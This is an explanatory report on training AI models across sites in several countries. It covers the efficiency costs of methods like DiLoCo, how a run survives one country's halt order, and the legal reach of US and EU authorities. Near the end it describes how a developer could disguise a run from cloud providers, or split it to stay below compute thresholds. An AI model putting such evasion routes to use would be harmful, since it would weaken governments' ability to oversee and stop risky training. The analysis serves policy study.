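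The two-site run was also slower, taking 19 hours and 48 minutes compared with 5 hours and 41 minutes on Snellius alone. The researchers report a communication overhead of about 6%, but this comes from a separate test with both replicas on LUMI and H = 1,000. Exchanging weights and saving a copy of the model took about 110 seconds per round regardless of the interval, which was 32% of the time at H = 100, the interval they give for their method.

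### Why the results disagree

The table shows how far DiLoCo's loss was above that of ordinary training in each test.

| Test | Weights | Replicas | H | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 4 | 30 | 0.006 |
| Charles and colleagues | 550 million | 8 | 30 | 0.045 |
| Jaghouar and colleagues | 150 million | 8 | 500 | 0.004 |
| Jaghouar and colleagues | 1.1 billion | 4 | 125 | 0.023 |
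| Jaghouar and colleagues | 1.1 billion | 4 | 500 | 0.057 |
| Acker and colleagues | 550 million | 8 | 100 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| Palanciyan and colleagues | 0.6 billion | up to 3 | 100 | 0.21 |
| Palanciyan and colleagues | 0.6 billion | 2 | 100 | 0.29 |

Model size and H matter, but they can't fully explain these differences. The smallest model in the table had the longest interval and the lowest extra loss.

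Training length explains some of the difference. That smallest model trained on about 370 billion tokens, or some 2,500 per weight, which gave DiLoCo time to recover from its slow start. The model on the supercomputers trained on about 4 billion tokens, fewer than seven per weight. Its training probably ended while DiLoCo was still far behind. The conversion into computing assumes 20 tokens per weight, so the factor of 3.5 is also very rough.

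Tuning is probably at least as important. Charles and colleagues searched for good settings for each number of replicas, while Acker and colleagues took theirs from published work and also used a different optimizer, Muon, alongside AdamW inside each replica. On the supercomputers, a higher learning rate improved the single-site model from 28.2 to 24.5. Measured in loss, this improvement is about two-thirds of the gap between one site and three. The original settings were evidently far from the best for ordinary training, and nobody knows how much better the cross-border run would have done with good ones.

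Studies also differ in what they hold constant. Palanciyan and colleagues point out that Photon, an earlier system for training at separate sites, beat its single-site baseline when both trained on the same number of tokens. But Photon's replicas took about eight times as many steps, with higher learning rates. Palanciyan and colleagues matched the number of steps and the total batch size, which removed that advantage.

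The best results come mostly from Google, which invented DiLoCo and can afford hundreds of test runs. A large developer planning a cross-border run could afford them too, so the scaling laws probably predict its efficiency loss better than the nanochat or supercomputer results do, though a small team would probably lose more.

### Extra chips and staff

A developer that needs 20% more chip time can train for 20% longer or use 20% more chips. Epoch AI puts the cost of Microsoft's Atlanta site at $24.1 billion, so adding 20% to a site like that would cost nearly $5 billion. Training for longer costs much less, but the delay matters if the developer is racing a competitor or expects a halt order.

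In the supercomputer run, the extra work for staff came from differences between the sites. Snellius uses NVIDIA chips and the other two use AMD chips, which need different software. Frontier's machines could reach the internet only through a proxy that cut off long-lived connections, so the researchers had to write a second version of the exchange. Each site also had its own queue and its own time limit on jobs, from 24 to 120 hours.

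A company that owns all its sites can avoid much of this by buying the same chips everywhere and setting its own rules. It would still need people at each site to replace failed parts and engineers who understand the less common training method. None of the FLOP figures include this work.

### A few large sites or thousands of small ones

A cross-border run can have as few as one replica per country. Several campuses in the same country can train one replica together if fast fibre joins them, as NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Ashburn suggests.

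Suppose a developer has one large replica in each of four countries, connected by lines that keep the chips busy 95% of the time. The run needs 1.31 ÷ 0.95 = 1.38 times as much chip time as a run at one site under Epoch AI's rule, or 1.06 ÷ 0.95 = 1.12 times as much with the factor that Charles and colleagues measured for larger models. A run that would take 100 days at one site would therefore take 112 to 138 days with the same total number of chips.

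With 10,000 small sites that compute 83% of the time, the rule gives 6 ÷ 0.83 = 7.2, or about 720 days. That figure could easily be wrong, and there are two reasons to think it is too low. In DeepMind's first tests, 64 replicas did no better than 16. Also, when a batch of 63 million tokens is split among 10,000 sites instead of four, each site computes its gradient on only 6,300 tokens per step instead of almost 16 million, so its gradient is much noisier and the replicas drift further apart.

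A few dozen well-equipped sites fall somewhere in between. Rahman (2026) estimates in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that training across 34 sites of 16 chips each, linked by 100 Mbps lines, costs about three times as much as training in one place. Covenant-72B is a more hopeful example. It averaged at most about 25 replicas and roughly matched a conventional model that used slightly more computing.

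## What happens to the run when one country's site is shut down

After one government shuts down the site in its country, the other sites can continue training only if they still have the whole model and a way to combine their work. Whether they do depends on how the developer divided the model and where it keeps the coordinating software and saved copies of the model.

### When every site holds the whole model

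Suppose three sites in three countries each train a replica with DiLoCo, and one has to stop partway through a round. The other two still have the shared weights from the last synchronization, plus whatever their own replicas have learned since. They lose the halted site's unfinished round and all the computing it would have done later.

A round took about 38 minutes in INTELLECT-1 and would take 21 minutes for the trillion-weight model on the 25 Gbps line. Either run would therefore lose less than an hour of one site's work from the unfinished round, even if the order took effect just before an exchange.

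The run may also lose data that exists only at the halted site. If the sites compress their updates, this includes the site's error-feedback store, which holds changes it has not yet sent. Losing the site's portion of the training text could matter more. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists keeping private data in its own jurisdiction as a benefit of decentralised training. A run set up that way would lose the private data along with the site.

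Whether the other sites can carry on immediately depends on the software. In plain DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, the sites wait for each other, so one missing site can hold up all of them. Avraham and colleagues write that standard training software fixes the list of machines at the start, and that if one disappears during an exchange, the others wait until a time limit passes and then the whole job ends. The developer has to restart it from the last saved copy, without the missing site.

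Losing a site is a nuisance, but large developers routinely deal with interruptions. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. The first DiLoCo experiments suggest that losing a site would barely affect the model's performance.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

Google DeepMind published Decoupled DiLoCo in April 2026 to keep replicas from waiting for one another. Each replica, called a "learner", trains independently. A separate program, the syncer, keeps the shared weights and the outer momentum. It does only simple arithmetic, so it runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips.

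In the experiments in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the researchers cut the model into 24 fragments. The syncer handles one fragment per step, so it returns to each fragment every 24 steps. Handling a fragment involves five stages:

1. **Report.** Each learner sends the syncer the number of steps and tokens it has processed since it last received this fragment. It keeps training in the meantime.
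2. **Quorum.** The syncer waits until at least K learners have reported. K was 1 in most of the tests.
3. **Grace window.** If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer so that more learners can take part.
4. **Merge.** The syncer collects the fragment from every learner that has reported, averages the changes and takes the outer step.
5. **Return.** The syncer sends out the new fragment. Each learner overwrites its own version and carries on.

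The length of the grace window depends on the spare time. The learners expect each new fragment two steps after sending the old one, so

spare time = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to merge and send)

If a step takes 10 seconds, the quorum takes 3 and the merge takes 8, there are 9 seconds to spare. The syncer can wait for most of that time without delaying any site.

Learners that have done more work count for more in the average. Each one has the weight

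tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

A learner that processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps has twice the weight of one that processed 12 million in 12 steps. A learner that has sent nothing has a weight of zero. When a site goes offline, the syncer therefore does the same calculation with one fewer term, and nobody has to restart the run.

A learner that falls slightly behind catches up as new fragments arrive. A learner returning after a long absence has to copy the weights and the optimizer's running averages from a healthy learner, then apply the fragments that arrived during the copying. A replacement site in another country would join the same way.

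The other learners keep training during the copying, but the design requires the copying to finish within H steps. For the trillion-weight model, sending three 32-bit numbers per weight over the 25 Gbps line would take 64 minutes. That is 384 steps of 10 seconds, three times the H of 128 in the earlier example. The developer would need a faster line, a longer interval or a pause in training.

### The failure tests

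The researchers simulated hardware failures in a cluster much larger than the one they had. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, one fails about every 26 seconds. Each failure removes the chip's whole group from the run for a random length of time.

The table shows the results for 1.2 million chips. Useful work is the share of the chips' time that goes into training steps. Uptime is the share of time when at least some chips are training.

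| Training method | Useful work | Uptime |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, fixed set of chips | 27% | 27% |
| Ordinary training that regroups around failed chips | 58% | 59% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 learners | 70% | 90% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 learners | 82% | 99% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 88% | 100% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 93% | 100% |

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with the 27%. The 58% is a fairer comparison because it comes from ordinary training that can also continue on fewer chips.

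The failures did little harm to the model. The researchers trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, shrinking the batches to match the simulated failures. With eight learners, the model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests. A model trained the ordinary way under the same failure rate averaged 69.7 and 59.4.

These tests covered hardware faults, which are temporary and, in the simulation, affected all the learners. A legal shutdown removes one particular site, possibly for good. With eight equal learners, losing one would leave 87.5% of the chips, which happens to be close to the 88% in the table. But repairs would not bring the lost chips back, and any later fault would reduce the number further.

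Another experiment in the same paper is closer to a shutdown. The researchers trained a model with 2 billion weights on four permanent learners and repeatedly added and removed others, as if spare chips were available only at night. In the most extreme version, the number of learners rose from 4 to 16 and then fell back to 4, so the run lost three-quarters of its computing each time. The final model averaged 60.7 on text tests, compared with 60.6 for a run with four learners throughout. The departures were planned and the model was small, but the result suggests that a run can lose most of its sites at once without damaging what the model has learned.

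Google also tested the method over real distances by training a model with 12 billion weights on eight learners in four regions of the United States: three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Douillard puts the connections between the regions at 2 to 5 Gbps. The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data centre, because each exchange fitted within a single training step.

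According to the announcement, this was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same regions. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the conventional run, as a developer would for a serious project. The more useful finding is that distance barely slowed Decoupled DiLoCo. But a US halt order would have covered all eight learners, and the simulated failures were in other runs. The evidence that a run can survive losing a country therefore comes from combining separate experiments.

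### When the sites hold different layers

If the developer splits the model by layers, shutting down one site can stop the run immediately. Suppose one country's site holds the first half of the layers and another's holds the second half. If the second site stops, the first can still turn text into activations, but it can't get a prediction, a loss or a gradient from them.

The usual protection is to have several machines hold the same layers. *SWARM Parallelism* (2023) describes a method in which training continues as long as each stage (a group of consecutive layers) has at least one active machine. In a cross-border run, every stage therefore needs a machine outside any country that might order a halt. Two copies in the same country protect against a broken machine but not a halt order.

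The surviving machines may still be too few to keep the run at its former speed, because all the text has to pass through every stage and the slowest stage limits the speed of the whole run. Suppose there are seven stages with four equal machines each, and a halt order removes three of the four machines in one stage. The run loses only 11% of its computing power, but it moves at a quarter of its former speed until the developer reassigns machines from other stages. SWARM includes a procedure for doing this.

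Pluralis-8B, the model that Pluralis Research trained on volunteers' machines, had two setbacks of this kind. Around step 38,000, one stage lost much of its computing power and slowed the whole run. Near step 40,000, many contributors left at the same time. The model's loss rose briefly, then recovered within a few thousand steps, perhaps two or three days at the run's average pace.

Pluralis kept four machines of its own in each of the five middle stages and ran the first and last stages entirely itself, so no stage would have lost all its machines if the volunteers had dropped out. But if all of the company's machines for the first or last stage had been in one country, that country could have stopped the run, wherever the volunteers were.

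If a stage does lose every machine, the developer has to rebuild it. *All is Not Lost* (2025), a paper on recovering from such failures, describes several ways to do this:

- **Load a saved copy.** A new machine downloads the layers from storage. They are somewhat out of date, because the other stages have trained since the last save. Pluralis saved a copy every 500 steps, which at the run's average pace was about every eight hours.
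- **Keep a spare.** In a system called Bamboo, each machine also stores the next stage and repeats its computations. This uses extra computing throughout the run, and it would help against a halt order only if the spare were in a different country.
- **Start from the neighbours.** The paper's own method, CheckFree, gives the lost stage new starting weights taken from the stages before and after it, so it needs no saved copy.

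CheckFree seems best suited to losing one stage out of many. If a country shut down a site that hosted half the model, most of the neighbouring stages would be lost too, so the developer would need a saved copy or a spare.

Saved copies of large models are also slow to move. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 700 GB with its optimizer state, according to *All is Not Lost*. Downloading that at 500 Mbps would take a little over three hours.

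### When the coordinator or the only saved copy is in the halting state

A run can also depend on a country that hosts very little of its computing. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of centralisation in training networks: a single server that synchronises the model, and an organisation that assigns work to the machines and monitors them. A halt order could shut down either the server or the organisation's systems while leaving nearly all the chips running.

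Plain DiLoCo doesn't need a central server, because every site can keep its own copy of the shared weights and outer momentum and take the same outer step after each exchange.

Decoupled DiLoCo relies on a central syncer. The researchers ran it on stable machines and designed the system assuming it would stay up when learners failed. If the syncer were in the country that ordered the halt and had to shut down, learners in other countries would keep training because they never wait for it. But their copies of the model would drift further apart until the developer started a new syncer elsewhere.

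The new syncer could take its weights from any of the learners. Without a saved copy of the outer momentum, it would have to rebuild the momentum from zero. With μ = 0.9, as in the original DiLoCo, the momentum returns to 90% of its usual level in about 22 rounds, or about an hour and a half at 24 steps per round and 10 seconds per step. The interruption is therefore short if the developer has prepared for it, but could last much longer if the only people who know how to set up a syncer work at the halted site.

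The system also saves its full state from time to time. The syncer puts a marker in its messages, and each learner saves its own state when the marker arrives, so that the files form a consistent snapshot. After a restart, a learner missing from the snapshot can copy another learner's state. The developer only has to make sure that the files are also available outside the country that ordered the halt.

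Pluralis-8B had a different central service, the Authorizer, which admitted new machines and issued the short-lived credentials that machines needed to connect to each other. If the Authorizer had shut down, training could have continued for a while, but no new machines could have joined, and the existing ones could not have renewed their credentials when they expired.

The location of the saved copies matters most when no other site holds a complete live copy of the model. In a DiLoCo run, every other site holds one, so losing the saved copies does little harm. If the run is split by layers or confined to a single site, and the only saved copy is in the country that ordered the halt, the developer may have to start again from the beginning.

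### How much longer the run takes

Suppose the remaining sites have everything they need. The run then slows down in proportion to the computing it has lost. If a share s is gone, the others work at 1 − s of the previous total speed, so

new remaining time = old remaining time ÷ (1 − s)

If one of three equal sites shuts down on day 50 of a 100-day run, the other two have two-thirds of the original computing power and need 75 more days to finish instead of 50. The table gives the same calculation for other divisions of computing power, also with a halt on day 50.

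| Computing lost | Example | Days still needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | one of ten equal sites | 56 | 6 days |
| 33% | one of three equal sites | 75 | 25 days |
| 50% | one of two equal sites | 100 | 50 days |
| 75% | three of four equal sites | 200 | 150 days |
| 90% | one site with nine-tenths of the chips | 500 | 450 days |

A small site abroad preserves the model but does little to keep the run on schedule. If the site has a tenth of the run's chips, 50 remaining days of training become 500. A developer would probably look for more chips rather than wait that long.

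The Decoupled DiLoCo tests with temporary learners support the rule. Half of the computation used four learners and half used more. The rule predicts 0.5 + 0.5 × 4/8 = 0.75 of the usual time with eight learners for the second half, and 0.625 with 16. The reported times are 0.75 and 0.62.

For a run with very few sites, the rule may slightly overstate the time needed, because training is more efficient per FLOP with fewer replicas. By Epoch AI's estimate of the efficiency lost per replica, going from three sites to two would take about 69 days instead of 75. However, the developer has to stretch the schedule for reducing the learning rate, as happened with Covenant-72B.

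The developer could also finish on day 100 and accept a slightly worse model. The three-site run would then have used five-sixths of its planned computing. Its final loss would be about 0.9% higher, by the rough conversion between computing and loss for ordinary training.

### Spreading compared with relocation

Spreading a run across several countries has disadvantages even if no government ever intervenes. Planning to relocate if a halt order comes has few disadvantages until then, but training stops completely while the developer finds and prepares another site. Which approach is better depends on how likely an order is.

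Suppose that spreading adds 10 days to a 100-day run, and that an order would delay it by another 25 days, as in the three-site example. Suppose also that relocation would mean 90 days without training. If p is the chance of an order, the expected delays are

spreading: 10 + 25p

relocation: 90p

The expected delays are equal when 10 = 65p, so p is about 15%. Spreading the run has the lower expected delay only if the chance of a halt order is above about 15%.

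The figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If spreading added 38 days, the upper estimate for four sites, the chance of an order would have to exceed 58% for spreading to be worthwhile. If the developer had to build a new site, which might take two years, a 1.4% chance would be enough to justify spreading. If it already had a suitable site abroad and could move there in 20 days, relocating would always lose less time, because an order would delay the spread run by 25 days.

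The calculation also assumes that only one government might order a halt, but a run in three countries could be halted by any of three governments. Suppose each independently has a 20% chance of ordering a halt on day 50. There is a 38% chance that exactly one site shuts down, which delays the run by 25 days, and a 10% chance that two do, which delays it by 100 days. The expected delay is then about 19 days, and there is also a 0.8% chance of losing all three sites. If the developer instead trains in a single country with the same 20% chance of a halt and relocates if one is ordered, the expected delay is 18 days, or a few more if the new host might also order a halt. A developer that spreads its run therefore gains most if it fears one government in particular and has good reason to trust the others.

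A developer with a competitor close behind may care more about avoiding a long halt than about minimizing expected delay, because three months without any training could be worse than a certain loss of 10 days. A developer that prefers relocation would still have to find chips abroad, but it can protect its progress by regularly sending a full saved state there, which takes about an hour for the trillion-weight model on the 25 Gbps line.

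## What one state can still stop when a single company owns the run

A government can address a halt order to a site or to the company that runs it. An order to a site covers the chips in one place, and it works even if the company refuses, because police can lock the building and the grid operator can cut the power. It has no force across the border, so a run spread over several countries can continue more slowly on the remaining chips.

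A state can order the company to stop the run in every country that hosts it. An engineer at headquarters could probably do this in minutes, since the company's own software starts and stops the jobs at every site, and the run would then never finish. But the state can't send police to the foreign sites, so it depends on people obeying the order.

A company usually has good reasons to obey a halt order from its home state, which can fine it, freeze its accounts and prosecute its directors and staff. In the United States, a wilful violation of export-control or emergency-powers law carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. A chief executive who lives in California faces these penalties even if the chips are in Finland.

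### From headquarters to a site abroad

A foreign branch is legally part of the company, so an order to the company covers it directly. A subsidiary is a separate company under the law of the country where it is registered, so the home state normally orders the parent to act, and the parent uses its votes and its right to appoint directors to make the subsidiary stop. Some laws bind the subsidiary directly. US sanctions on Iran and Cuba, for example, cover foreign companies that Americans own or control, whereas most other US sanctions cover only US companies and their branches, US citizens and residents, and people in the United States.

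At a rented site, the order requires the developer to stop its own job. The cloud company that owns the chips need not act unless the order also covers it.

| Who runs the site abroad | How the home state can stop it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A branch of the developer | Order to the developer | The host state seizes the site |
| A subsidiary | Order to the parent, which instructs the subsidiary | Local directors or courts refuse |
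| A cloud company from the home state | Order to the developer, the cloud company or both | Host law forbids the cloud company to cut off a customer |
| A cloud company from another state | Order to the developer | The cloud company keeps the machines and whatever is on them |

Courts have sometimes kept a state from blocking a foreign subsidiary's deliveries. In 1965, the US Treasury told Fruehauf, an American trailer maker, to stop its French subsidiary from delivering trailers bound for China. Fruehauf owned about two-thirds of the subsidiary, but the French directors went to court, and the court put an administrator in charge of the company for three months. The subsidiary delivered the trailers, and the Treasury accepted that the American parent was no longer in control. In 1982, a Dutch court ordered a US-owned company to deliver seismic equipment for the Soviet Union despite a US export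 ban.

Staff can also side with the host state. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia, the company's Chinese unit told its employees they could refuse instructions from outside China.

A DiLoCo run is unusually exposed to seizure by a host government because every site holds the whole model. A government that put its own administrator in charge of a site would get the weights as well as the chips. It might not get the engineers who know how to continue the run, and it would have only that site's share of the computing power.

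Some host states have laws that forbid compliance with foreign orders. The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids EU companies to comply with certain listed foreign laws, mostly US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Rules China adopted in 2021 let its commerce ministry prohibit compliance with foreign measures it considers unjustified. A government could use such a law against a foreign halt order, and the company would then have to break the law in one country or the other. It would probably obey the state where it has more to lose. For a US developer whose executives, investors and most valuable sites are in the United States, that is the home state.

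A state that only hosts a site has much less power over the company. It can shut the site and threaten the company's other business there, but the company may decide that finishing the model is worth more than what it would lose there.

### What US law authorizes

The main US emergency-powers law for business is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. He can then prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Congress did not include a power to stop training in the law.

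The law is a poor fit for a run by American staff on an American company's own campus in Texas, because little foreign property is involved. It fits a cross-border run better, because such a run involves leases with foreign cloud companies and payments to foreign subsidiaries. A US developer that spreads its run abroad to escape a halt order might therefore give the president a stronger legal basis for issuing one.

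The law also exempts "informational materials". In 2020, two federal judges relied on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that weights are informational materials too, but it is unclear whether a court would agree.

Export-control law rests on a different statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licences for goods, software and technology that leave the United States, move between foreign countries or change hands within a foreign country. The department can also restrict certain work by Americans wherever they are. In October 2022 it restricted their work for advanced chip factories in China, and American engineers stopped work there within days. The statute does not give the department general control over what a US company computes on its own chips at home.

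In June 2026, the department used export controls against two finished models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic, the developer, as saying that the directive covered any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored customer access to Fable 5 on 1 July, about three weeks after the suspension.

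A letter to one company thus ended access to two models for users in every country. A cross-border run with a US owner could face the same kind of order, because the directive depended on who had access, not where the chips were. But the directive did not require Anthropic to stop computing. If a directive in the same terms covered a model still in training, the developer would have to cut off its foreign staff and probably its foreign sites, while American staff at American sites could apparently continue.

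### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or require the developer to withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

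These powers cover any developer that offers its model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. They govern the model's availability on the market and do not include a power to stop training. The Act does not apply to research and development on a model before it goes on the market. However, under the Commission's guidelines, safety duties for the largest models apply during training, so a developer that intends to sell in the EU has to assess risks while the run is under way.

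Losing the European market might persuade a developer to halt if it needs European customers to pay for the run. It would matter less to a developer that wants the model mainly for its own research. A developer could also finish the run, sell the model elsewhere and come back to Europe later.

An EU member state could presumably close a site on its own territory under national law, for example on grounds of public safety. That order would apply to a building and would have the limits described above.

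### Is an update an export?

In a cross-border run, the developer sends data about the model abroad at every synchronization. If the law treated each transfer as an export of the model, a government could stop the exchange by refusing a licence.

The United States briefly had a rule that came close, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It required a licence to send certain weights to any country. Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025) explains that the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the government would presume that each application should be denied. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the rule exempted models whose weights were widely available, and closed models less powerful than the most powerful of those.

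Suppose a developer trains the trillion-weight model from the earlier examples on 20 tokens per weight. The total is 6 × 10¹² × 20 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model would pass the threshold on day 83 of a 100-day run. The sites would be free to exchange anything before that day, but each later update would let a foreign site compute the new weights of a covered model.

An update may not have counted as weights. In DiLoCo it is a list of changes to the old weights and is useless without them, and in SparseLoCo it leaves out more than 98% of the numbers. But the foreign site already has the old weights, so the update is all it needs to get the new ones, and a sensible regulator would look at what the recipient ends up with. If the sites split the model by layers, neither has to receive the other's weights, so a rule on weights would be harder to apply.

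The foreign site also produces weights through its own training. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, extended the control to some weights that companies produced abroad on chips based on US technology in its *AI Diffusion Rule*. The Bureau also warned cloud companies that they risked aiding an illegal export if they helped certain foreign customers train a covered model.

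The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office decided that this announcement was itself a new rule and should have been submitted to Congress, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. The uncertainty ended on 19 November 2026, when a new rule removing the control on weights took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

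So a US developer no longer needs a licence under that control to send updates to its own site in, say, Finland. But US law still limits dealings with embargoed countries and support for certain military uses, and the June directive suggests that the department can restrict one company at short notice.

Even a complete ban on sending updates abroad would not halt a run. Suppose one site is in the United States and two equal sites are in Europe. The European sites could keep exchanging updates with each other while the American site trained alone. The developer would end up with two models, each finished later or performing worse than the one it had planned. To stop the run, the US government would have to order the company to stop.

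### Chips, cloud companies and money

The November 2026 rule mainly governs who may use chips abroad. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 GPUs, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

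Three features bear on cross-border runs:

- **Linked sites count together.** The limit applies across data centres that share workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". Sites that train one model with DiLoCo would probably meet this description, even with a slow line between them.
- **Chips already abroad are covered.** If a data centre starts using its chips for a restricted customer, it needs US permission at that point, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.
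- **The operator's nationality doesn't matter.** WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule applies to foreign operators who had no part in importing the chips, and has no exception for sites that US companies run.

If a Chinese developer rented 500 H100s in each of three countries, it would stay below the limit at every site but exceed it in total. The US government could then act against the chips in all three countries, even if it owned none of the chips and bordered none of the countries.

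The rule does not authorize a halt order against an American or French developer that trains for itself. It may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau previously advised that export rules do not cover the service of providing computing power, and that it supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. Congress has not passed the bill.

All this depends on the supply chain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. US rules also cover foreign-made advanced chips based on US technology, wherever they are going. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the main alternative supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026. But the controls leak, and Epoch AI also finds trade data consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion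 of chips into China through Malaysia.

Cutting off supplies or repairs is a slow way to stop a run that already has its chips. If 1% of a site's chips failed for good each month and the developer couldn't replace any, the site would still have 97% of them after three months. But US rules can make servicing risky. The risk-intelligence company Kharon describes guidance from May 2025 that treats even storing or servicing Huawei's Ascend chips as presumptively illegal, because Huawei probably had them made with US technology without permission.

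A cloud company can act much faster because it can close a customer's account, and many developers depend on one. OpenAI rents most of its computing from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents most of its computing from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. All five cloud companies are American, so if a developer refused to stop a run, the US government could order its cloud company to stop it, including at the company's sites abroad unless the host state prevented it.

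Foreign sites have to pay for electricity, rent and staff, and a government can also forbid banks to handle those payments. The United States has particular influence because many international payments are in dollars and pass through US banks. The November rule also concerns lenders, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises anyone who finances a foreign data centre to check its customers. But a developer that had paid three months ahead could finish a run before a payment freeze affected the site.

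### Where the chips are and who owns them

Nobody seems to have published a good count of AI chips by country for 2026. Epoch AI says its ownership data did not cover location as of early 2026. Its most recent estimate by country is for May 2025, when the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but the number of data centres is a poor guide to the number of AI chips in them.

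At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's current share at roughly 5%. It puts China's at roughly 11% by electric power but 5% by computing power, because Chinese chips do less with the same electricity.

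Suppose a run's chips were spread over the world in the same proportions and 50 days of training were left. The table shows how long the remaining chips would need to finish. In the last row, one US company owns the run.

| What stops | Computing lost | Days still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in a country with 5% of the chips | 5% | 53 |
| Sites in China | 15% | 59 |
| All chips of the five large US companies, in any country | 71% | 172 |
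| Sites in the United States | 75% | 200 |
| The company's sites everywhere | 100% | never finishes |

The United States could lawfully stop more than the 75% on its territory, because US companies own many of the chips elsewhere. If they owned all the chips outside China, the United States could stop 85%, and the remaining 50 days of training would take 333.

A developer that feared a US order would not choose these proportions. It would put as little of the run as possible in the United States, and it could find enough chips elsewhere for one run. About 46,000 H100s running at 30% of their peak speed could train the trillion-weight model in 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, so Europe's 5% would be about 800,000, or 17 times as many as the run needs. Most of these chips are surely already in use, and many belong to US companies.

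A state's power to halt a run therefore depends less on its share of the world's chips than on its hold over the company. The United States could stop an American developer even if all its chips were in Europe. If a European developer trained on its own chips in Europe, the United States could make new chips hard to get but would struggle to stop the run in time.

### Does spreading weaken control over a company?

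Kryś and colleagues argue that the new training methods could erode governments' ability to shut models down. They distinguish "distributed" training, in which a central organization coordinates distant sites, from "decentralised" training, in which a community contributes the machines and nobody is in charge. Their concern about shutdown mostly applies to the decentralised kind, and slides for the paper label AI that nobody can shut down as speculative. A run with one owner is distributed in their sense, and somebody can still switch it off. The company's home state keeps the power to stop the whole run, though a host state loses it, as they would expect.

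They see a different risk for such runs, which they call compute structuring: a developer could divide one run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a modest customer. The companies might notice the regular exchange of data between sites, but they would have to share information to recognize it as one run. The developer could also vary the timing to disguise the pattern. In INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronized only every 38 minutes, and a delay of a few more steps would have disguised it. A government can't order a halt to a run it doesn't know about, so secrecy threatens the home state's power more than distance does.

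Kryś and colleagues also expect export controls to stay relevant, because training with less communication doesn't need less computing. The controls do seem relevant to which countries can build up enough chips for large runs, but they help less once a halt order is necessary, because by then the developer has its chips.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025) gives a less worrying picture. It reports the view of two researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre computing to train frontier models, even if they combine several sites. Governments can track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies know which customers rent at scale. Figures for the end of 2025 support the researchers' view of ownership, which had, if anything, become more concentrated.

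With Streaming DiLoCo, the trillion-weight run needs a 25 Gbps line, which a company can rent without laying new fibre. This weakens Transformer's argument that developers would need huge amounts of new fibre between sites, which would be easy to spot. The argument still holds for ordinary training over long distances. Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning needs less communication and might make runs harder to monitor.

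Monitoring also only helps a government identify whom to address. A list of a dozen owners is most useful to the state where they are headquartered, which for most is the United States. A European government with the same list could still close only the sites in its own territory.

The policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that developers can work out exactly how to avoid rules based on an amount of computing. If a data centre has to check the identity of customers who use more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer can split its run into three or four parts. The arithmetic works for the trillion-weight run, since three equal sites would each do 4 × 10²⁵ of its 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, well below the limit.

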